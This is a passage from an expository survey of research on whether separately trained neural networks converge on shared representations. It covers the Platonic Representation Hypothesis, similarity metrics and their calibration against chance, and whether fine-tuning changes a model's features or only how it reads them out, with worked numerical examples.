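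These planets were simpler than the original ones because they all orbited a sun of the same strength. The acceleration depended only on position, so the network did not have to infer any masses. Two positions are then practically enough to determine the whole orbit. The two networks may therefore differ mostly in which part of the same information they make easy to read. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which don't show whether a network would use Newton's law to extrapolate when it learns a new task.

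The first half of this reply supports the idea that prediction is a neutral objective, because it attributes some of the original failure to the input format, but the second half does not. Liu and colleagues used the same data and objective for both networks, and the length of the window determined which description of the orbit was more precise. They chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires no more. The longer window gave more accurate forecasts, so a designer who wants a Newtonian model has to build that preference into the architecture and accept a loss of accuracy. A short window is still a much weaker hint than the law of gravity itself, because many physical laws depend only on the recent past.

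### How the training data weights features

The choice of training text also affects what a language model learns, because the loss is an average over all tokens. A feature's contribution is

average saving = share of tokens on which it helps × bits saved on each of them.

A feature that saves 0.1 bits on a tenth of all tokens saves an average of 0.01 bits per token. One that saves 5 bits once in a million tokens saves an average of 0.000005 bits, which is 2,000 times less. A network with unlimited capacity and training could learn both. A limited network reduces its loss most by learning the features that save the most for the capacity they use, so the rare feature would have to use 2,000 times less capacity to save as much per unit of capacity. If the rare case were 2,000 times more common in the text, the two features would save the same amount on average.

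Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain why a network's average loss falls smoothly as it grows, while particular skills can appear suddenly. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, and that the kth most common piece is useful in a share of examples proportional to

k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. If every piece saves the same number of bits and the network learns the most common ones first, the avoidable loss that remains after n pieces is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each piece takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. Learning a piece also requires a minimum number of examples. With α = 0.4, the hundredth piece is about 630 times rarer than the first, so learning it takes about 630 times as much data.

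To test the theory, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and larger networks learned more of them. Performance on each puzzle improved abruptly, although the average loss fell smoothly.

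The evidence from language models was more tentative. In a family of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the average loss mostly followed the predicted kind of curve. But predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several pieces of knowledge.

The position tokens that Liu and colleagues studied are a more recent example of the effect of frequency, though there the limit was data, not capacity. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, the error in the network's map of positions followed

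1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of different position tokens and D is the amount of training data. Doubling V makes each token rarer and multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling D divides it by about 2.2. Making the representation larger hardly helped once it had about eight dimensions.

If the quantization model is right, networks trained on the same text should learn the same pieces in roughly the same order, which would favour shared concepts. Larger networks would learn more of the rare pieces. But the text determines the order, so whoever decides how much of it is computer code, poetry or medical records influences which pieces a model of a given size leaves out.

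### Fractured and entangled representations

Even the same objective, data and architecture may not determine what a network represents. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. The second network had the same architecture, but the researchers trained it in the ordinary way, from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

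Each input is a point in the picture, so each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, most of these pictures were symmetrical, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, they were an irregular patchwork, with no left-right symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could smoothly open the skull's mouth, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

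Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as drawing the two matching halves of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, so later features could build on the symmetry, whereas ordinary training optimized the network for the finished picture from the start.

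Kumar and colleagues argue that large models may have the same problem. Their evidence includes an analysis of an Othello network that found many narrow rules instead of one general rule for flipping discs. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already held discs. An older example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They accept that it may have learned one general method of counting, but point out that it may only have learned more special cases.

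Drawing a single picture is also about as narrow as a training objective can be. Park's networks formed a shared map when they were trained to answer several kinds of question about the same cities. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which one network learns to draw many skulls, but leave open whether it would learn the symmetry the skulls share.

Later work shows that ordinary training does not always produce such disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks on Picbreeder images and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed much clearer symmetry. To measure this order, they counted how many weights they could change slightly without making the object unrecognisable to an image-reading AI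 model. Their method scored above zero on all three test images, while three standard methods of removing weights scored zero. The result depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed from image to image.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. They also tested the method on division with remainders, using a transformer that normally fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the transformer needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems. But it also developed highly regular activity without the reward, after about 79,000 steps. The skull's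 representation may therefore be fractured partly because the task included no new problems to solve.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on next-token prediction and found that they kept five hidden processes in separate directions, which is also evidence against entanglement. Larger models with 480 dimensions did much the same even though they had room for a joint representation, so lack of space doesn't explain the separation. However, these processes were separate by design, and the parts of natural text may be harder to separate.

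How a network organises its knowledge can affect what it loses in later training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) fine-tuned networks on one part of a pattern and checked what happened to the rest. For one pattern, the V-shaped function y = |x|, they trained networks only on the right-hand side, repeatedly towards a new slope and back to the old one. Networks built by hand to use one slope for both sides kept the left-hand side intact much better than networks trained from scratch. This advantage depended on the new examples fitting the network's existing organisation, and large changes of slope could still break the symmetry between the two sides.

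Even an ideally organised representation may not be unique. Between −1 and 1, the function y = |x| is identical to part of a repeating zigzag. One network could represent the data as a single V with an adjustable slope, and another as a zigzag with an adjustable frequency. Both would be well organised and fit every example, but they would give different values beyond 1. Lehman and Stanley suggest that the best choice may depend on what the experimenter intends, or that there may be no single best one.

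## Whether separately trained models converge on one representation

A network's objective, its architecture and the order in which it learns can all change how it organises what it has learned. Huh and colleagues expect these differences to shrink as models improve. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover that world.

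### Agreement between vision and language models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. Models that transferred well to new tasks tended to represent the same photographs of places as most alike, while those that transferred badly differed more from one another.

A vision model and a language model take different inputs, so comparing them requires matched pairs. The researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

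Language and vision models' lists of neighbours overlapped more when the language model predicted text better and when the captions were more detailed. But the overlap reached only 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than purely visual models did. Further training on ImageNet labels reduced the CLIP models' agreement with language models, so in that case a narrower objective moved the representations apart.

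### Three pressures and an idealised proof

Huh and colleagues name two pressures towards convergence besides the multitask scaling hypothesis. The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks come closer to the best possible representation, and therefore to one another. This would make networks with different objectives converge only if those objectives have similar optimal solutions, which is the point in dispute. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. But the simplest solution to one task can leave out something needed for another.

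They also give a proof for an idealised world made up of separate events. A contrastive learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If f(a) and f(b) are its representations of observations a and b, the best solution satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose each makes up 1% of all observations, and they form 0.1% of the pairs. That is ten times the 0.01% expected by chance, so the logarithm is about 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for sentences. A learner trained on either therefore arrives at the same similarities.

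The proof covers models trained on different kinds of data with the same objective, so it doesn't apply to learners with different goals. Real pictures and sentences also don't correspond one to one. A sentence about freedom of speech, for example, has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information.

If models with different objectives reached the same representation, that would count strongly against goal-relativity, because the objective could not have determined the result. It would not settle the matter, though. The argument doesn't cover special-purpose systems, and two models can have a high similarity score even when one lacks a feature the other has or they differ in readout. Their representations might also match because the models learned from similar data.

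### Calibrating similarity against chance

Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about whether the scores show convergence at all. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can seem more alike by chance.

The first is width, the number of features in a layer. CKA adds up squared covariances between two networks' features, and chance covariances don't cancel when squared. If two networks each had 1,024 features of random noise, their CKA on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.5. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

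The second is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which caption and repeated the whole search for the best layers many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

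(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and the score no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

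A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each place six pictures along a line.

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for one neighbour is 1, the maximum. But the distance from the cat to the car is 10 in model A and 100 in model B, and CKA is only 0.11.

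### Neighbours in a larger collection

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore used much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car seen from the same angle, while the language model matches the photograph's caption with a caption about the same make of car.

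Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was not inevitable. One of these pairs was DINOv2, which learned without captions, and CLIP's image network, which learned from them. A difference in training objective therefore separated models much less than the difference between images and text did, although the two vision models' training data also differed.

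When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The original test had also used about 1%, so they concluded that it had measured agreement on broad categories. More detailed captions increased agreement on finer structure, but it levelled off at between 100 and 250 words and stayed well below the agreement between two vision models.

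Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, agree that a larger collection tests finer distinctions, and attribute at least part of the fall in the score to this. In their own test, with between 256 and 16,384 photographs, doubling the collection typically cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third. It cut the overlap between two vision models by about 14%, and between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points by under 1%. The fall in the score therefore shows how little fine structure vision and language models share, but it doesn't mean that the models are becoming less alike.

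### Relations and distances at both scales

Neighbour overlap is a local measure of which inputs are related, while CKA is a global measure that also depends on how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by measuring both relations and distances at each scale.

Their global measure of relations uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the example with six pictures, both trees link the cat to the dog, the car to the truck and the apple to the pear. Model A's tree also links the dog to the car and the truck to the apple, while model B's links the dog to the apple and the pear to the car. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

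To bring in distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ is now the tolerance for differences in length. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

On the same 204 pairs of models, both measures of relations stayed above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. They also ranked the pairs almost identically (correlation 0.968). With τ at 0.1, the local score kept 39.2% of its value and the global score 34.9%. With τ at 0.01, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Stricter weights necessarily lower the scores, so it matters more that the scores also rose less with model size. You et al. concluded that models converge on relations at both scales and much less on distances.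 They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

Shi and colleagues dispute the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the example are of this kind, as were about 88% of those in the real models, so most of the evidence for global agreement repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours. The remaining links, which connect separate groups, matched more often than chance in almost every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

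### How calibration can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned the finding that global convergence disappears after calibration. The chance level of CKA is

√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs and D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. It therefore varies from layer to layer. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level, and these may not be the layers that match best.

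For example, suppose a small model's best CKA score is 0.30 and its highest chance level is 0.10, so its calibrated score is about 0.22. A larger model's best score is 0.35, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.25, which lowers its calibrated score to 0.13 and makes the larger model seem less similar. If the chance level in its best layer is only 0.10, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.28, and the larger model would still score higher.

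The table gives the average correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA with a vision model.

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, the one family whose raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any family.

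This neither establishes nor rules out global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Even the better-supported trend, in neighbour overlap, can depend on how researchers prepare the features. Huh and colleagues limit extreme feature values before comparing models. Without this step, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

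### Two objectives and one order of distances

Most of these comparisons mix differences in objective with differences in data. Shi and colleagues isolated the objective in a simplified model with a finite set of inputs, where more similar inputs are more likely to appear as a pair. One learner uses the contrastive loss described earlier for images, and the other uses a variant called the spectral contrastive loss. With unlimited data, the first recovers the true squared distances D. The second learns

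2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a constant that sets how strongly pairing depends on similarity. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so a ratio of 4 shrinks to 2.2. The formula never changes which of two distances is greater. Both learners therefore agree on every nearest neighbour and on the spanning tree, and the objective affects only emphasis.

Simulations confirmed the result, but only with a very large amount of data. The two learners ranked all the distances among eight test inputs identically in none of 96 trials with about 270 million examples, and in 94 of 96 with 17 billion. The prediction failed in real image networks trained on 500,000 pictures. All 64 pairs of networks with different objectives differed even on neighbours by more than the preset tolerance. So these two objectives can in principle lead to the same order of distances, but ordinary training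 didn't produce it. The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that make different features worth tracking, such as rewards for reaching a row or a column of a grid.

### The shared-data explanation

Models could also agree because people produced their data. People choose what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to keep, and their cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. They also write about the same objects, using categories that suit human purposes. Vision and language models learn from these pictures and texts, often from the same websites. Both might group cars with trucks because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. A model trained on the motion of galaxies or the folding of proteins might learn very different concepts.

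A defender of convergence can reply that people have a word for cars partly because cars have a lot in common. Human selection and the structure of the world could both contribute to convergence. Training on a much wider range of data might reduce the influence of human interests, but even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed and pointed at things they wanted to see. Soto and Wentworth reached a similar position, that natural abstractions depend on the distinctions an observer's senses can make.

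*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared structure in the data can lead separately trained models to similar representations. The researchers invented pairs of languages in which every sentence is generated from a hidden tree with four levels of rules. The languages in a pair share the upper levels, which represent meaning, but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels. The researchers trained a separate transformer to predict the next symbol in each language, then gave the two networks translations of the same sentences. The sentences' nearest neighbours matched most closely between the networks' middle layers, and matched more closely when the languages shared more levels.

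The theory explains this pattern because an ideal predictor works up from the symbols to the hidden meaning, then back down to the next symbol, so the shared part is most prominent in the middle. This explanation holds equally well whether the shared levels come from the physical world or from human habits, so agreement alone can't show which is the source. All the networks also had the same objective.

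### Models of molecules and materials

The best evidence against a purely cultural explanation comes from scientific models. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. On small molecules, agreement between these two types exceeded the highest values reported for vision and language models. Agreement between sequence-based and structure-based protein models was nearly twice that of the best such pairs for small molecules.

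Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model. Photographic conventions and everyday language can't easily explain this. But most of the models that use atomic positions were trained to predict energies and forces, so their similarity is weak evidence about what different goals would produce. The string-based models were trained on other tasks, which makes their agreement with the atomic models more relevant, but for these simple molecules a string gives almost the same information as the atomic positions.

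People also chose the materials and how to calculate their energies. On familiar materials, models with the same training data and different architectures were more alike than models with the same architecture and different data. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a representation unlike those of the other accurate models. Shi and colleagues point out that the scores were not calibrated against chance. They also cite a study by Li and Walsh that compared individual atoms instead of whole structures and found almost no overlap in neighbours between some of the same types of model.

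High similarity can even be a sign of failure. Edamadaka and colleagues took models trained on materials and tested them on large, unfamiliar molecules. Almost all of the models predicted energies badly, yet by global measures their representations were more alike than they were on familiar materials. The models had converged on a representation that left out much of the information needed to describe the molecules.

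## Whether fine-tuning changes features or how they are used

Developers usually follow broad pretraining with fine-tuning on a narrower objective, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. If fine-tuning changes the features themselves, it could restore the dependence on goals that pretraining had reduced. If it changes only how the model uses them, assistants built for different purposes could still share most of their concepts.

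### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image network to a new task. Linear probing freezes the network and fits only a new output layer, while full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights.

A small linear case shows how full fine-tuning can do damage. Suppose a network scores how bear-like an animal is. It has one pretrained feature,

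h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where x₁ measures how well the animal's outline matches a bear's and x₂ how well its fur does. The output is v·h, and the correct score is 15x₁ + 15x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 4, so the feature already gives both cues equal weight, as it should. The new output weight v starts at zero. The fine-tuning data consists of line drawings, which show no fur, so x₂ is always zero.

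Let e be the correct score minus the network's output. Each small training step changes the three numbers in proportion to

v: e(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)
b₁: e·v·x₁
b₂: e·v·x₂.

Because x₂ is zero, b₂ never changes, but b₁ grows along with v. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 16, so training ends at b₁ = 5 and v = 3. The network then gives a bear's outline the correct score of 5 × 3 = 15, but a bear's fur gets 4 × 3 = 12. Linear probing would have kept b₁ and b₂ at 4 and set v to 3.75, which gives 15 for both.

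Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features only along directions present in the new data, and the output layer adapts to the changed features. In the example, training damaged the feature itself, since no value of v would now score both cues correctly.

Networks with two linear layers provably have this problem in general if the pretrained features are good and the new output layer starts at zero or at random. The error on unfamiliar inputs persists throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. In the example, the score for fur rises from 0 to 12 but never reaches 15. A simple remedy is to fit the output layer first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, fitting the output layer sets v to 3.75, which makes the error on the drawings zero, so fine-tuning leaves the feature unchanged.

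Real image networks behaved much as the theory predicts. On images like those used for fine-tuning, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On ten collections of different images, such as photographs after training on sketches, full fine-tuning fell to 59.3% and linear probing to 66.2%. Fitting the output layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network, gave the best averages on both, 85.7% and 68.9%. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten collections, both designed to closely resemble the original images.

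Direct measurements of the features supported the theory less strongly. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise bears from photographs of black and sloth bears, and were then tested on brown and polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of the familiar kinds of animal by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of the unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167, whereas in the linear case the unfamiliar direction does not move at all. Real photographs of different bears presumably have many directions in common, so training on one kind also changes the features of the other.

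### The thin-wrapper view

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found much less change in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from artificial grammars.

One of their tasks was to count how often a certain letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. For example, if there are always two more b's than a's, a model that can count a's only has to add two to get the number of b's. This method gives the right answer for all such strings but fails on others.

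The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is a small addition that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. They found three signs that the old ability was still there. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model use the old ability again and lose the new one. A linear probe could still recover the answers the pretrained model would have given. A few steps of further training on some of the pretraining data brought the old behaviour back. Removing weights is the most convincing test, because deletion is unlikely to create a skill, whereas further training might rebuild one. Tests on models trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, supported the same conclusion.

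If safety training only suppresses a dangerous ability with a wrapper, later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could accidentally remove the wrapper.

The artificial tasks favoured this result because the pretrained model usually had an ability useful for the new task. The researchers also studied only gentle fine-tuning, with steps often ten to a thousand times smaller than in pretraining. Kumar and colleagues' models underwent a harsher change because they had to learn a new output layer from scratch. Language models normally keep their output layer during fine-tuning, which makes large early errors less likely. Even so, new knowledge can end up outside the existing representation, as when Park's network stored new cities away from its shared map.

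Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied a more natural ability, how language models keep track of the things mentioned in a text. They found that fine-tuning preserved and strengthened the mechanism the model already had, according to *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026).

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked for continuity in the weights themselves. One can write any weight matrix as

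W = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V each hold a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ set how strongly the matrix connects each direction in one set to its partner in the other. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two versions of it, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on another model's long chains of reasoning. In both versions, post-training had multiplied most of the singular values by roughly the same factor and rotated U and V in almost the same way. The main exception was one of the attention matrices, which grew more than the others in the reasoning model. Two base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data did not differ by a uniform factor.

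He and Cao conclude that post-training reorients structure formed in pretraining. But any small change to a matrix with closely spaced singular values tends to rotate its left and right singular vectors together, so the matching rotations they found may partly reflect how little the weights changed. A small change in the weights can still have a large effect on particular features.

### Similar activity, different features

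In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured the same change in two ways and got very different results. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions, on four tasks. Chopra then compared each copy's activity with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

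Chopra also passed the activity through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The table gives the results for judging whether one sentence follows from another, after 2,000 training examples.

| Layer (of 26) | Raw activity | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

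Both columns can be right because cosine similarity depends mostly on whatever makes up most of the activity. Suppose that 91% of the squared length comes from a constant component that is the same for every input, and that the autoencoder subtracts it before looking for features. If the other 9% has a cosine similarity of only 0.557 before and after fine-tuning, the raw similarity is still

0.91 + 0.09 × 0.557 ≈ 0.96.

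The autoencoder can also exaggerate small changes. It sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a feature that drops from just above the threshold to just below it disappears from the sparse list. The autoencoder learned its features from the original model, so it may describe altered activity badly. Therefore, 0.960 probably understates the change in what the model represents, and 0.557 may overstate it.

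A model's answers can depend heavily on directions in which its representations vary little. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on science questions. When they kept only the ten directions in which its representations varied most, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 96.6%. A high similarity score that comes mainly from the directions with the most variation is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left the useful features unchanged.

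A crosscoder learns one list of sparse features from a base model and its fine-tuned version together, so the fine-tuned model isn't described only with the base model's features. Each feature gets one direction in the base model's activity and another in the fine-tuned model's. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost zero length, the feature seems to be specific to the fine-tuned model. This can be wrong, because the training penalty that keeps the features sparse can also shrink a weak shared feature's direction to zero in one of the models.

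According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), crosscoder comparisons suggest that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. These tokens come between the user's text and the answer, so a change there could alter how the model uses the text without altering how it represents each word.

Larger models may need to change less during fine-tuning. Li, Sen and colleagues fully fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, and measured how much the attention patterns in each layer changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical patterns, was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest that larger models have more features to reuse. But the two models also come from different generations,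 which may explain some of the gap.

Li, Sen and colleagues also found that the layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections for a task. They measured a connection's importance by estimating how much worse the answer would be if that connection carried activity from a corrupted input. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had therefore altered parts of the network that other tasks needed, rather than just adding a wrapper that left old abilities intact.

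### Representation and readout after post-training

Laubrock tested more directly whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it reads out those representations. The study used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

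Laubrock scored each answer by how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human". The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = √2 · z(A),

where A is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, and z converts this probability to a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives A = 50% and d′ = 0. If A is 83%, d′ is about 1.35. A negative value means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. A general bias towards answering "human" can't cause this, because it lowers every score equally.

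Linear probes separated AI text from human text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The d′ for the models' own answers was mostly near zero or negative. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means it would rate a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text only about 24% of the time.

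Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the information was easy to extract from the text itself. Finding it inside the models shows that their poor answers were not due to missing information, but it is not evidence of a world model in the strict sense.

Post-training made the answers worse on average, with many exceptions across models and texts. With the same plain prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six models was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that started at pure guessing, a fall of 0.34 would lower A from 50% to about 40%. With three different wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

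### Where the change occurs

The prompt gave the text, then the question and a cue for the answer. Laubrock fitted probes on each base model and applied them to its post-trained version, and vice versa. At the text positions, this lowered the probes' d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the final position, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. Many of the text probes scored close to the maximum, so small changes in the text's representation could have gone unnoticed. The short chats left more room to detect a loss, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

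Laubrock then copied internal activity between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activity at the text's positions did not change how well either model ranked the textbook summaries, while copying it at the positions after the text transferred the whole difference between the versions. By the middle of the network, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text when it reached the question.

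The change began before the output, though. Joining the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus to the remaining 24 layers of the base model gave a d′ of −0.50 on the textbook summaries, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned model. Because the combination did worse than the fine-tuned model, part of the effect may come from joining layers that had not trained together. But copying activity also pointed to the lower layers. Between layers 2 and 12 of Apertus, copying the text's own activity transferred 22% to 46% of the difference to the base model. In OLMo 2, it transferred none at any layer.

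Some information also became harder to find after post-training. In four of the six models, new probes fitted at the answer position did worse on at least one collection of texts. If the answer position is part of the representation, a change in readout alone would not explain this. Laubrock's conclusion that post-training mainly changes readout applies best to the representation of the text.

The models also used information about base rates differently after post-training. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Changing the figure from 20% to 80% should ideally shift the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or about 2.77. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of this amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general, which accounts for some of the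 increase.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a different judgement. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. A probe could separate true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. The table gives the d′ of the models' own answers, which has a maximum of 4.54.

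| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
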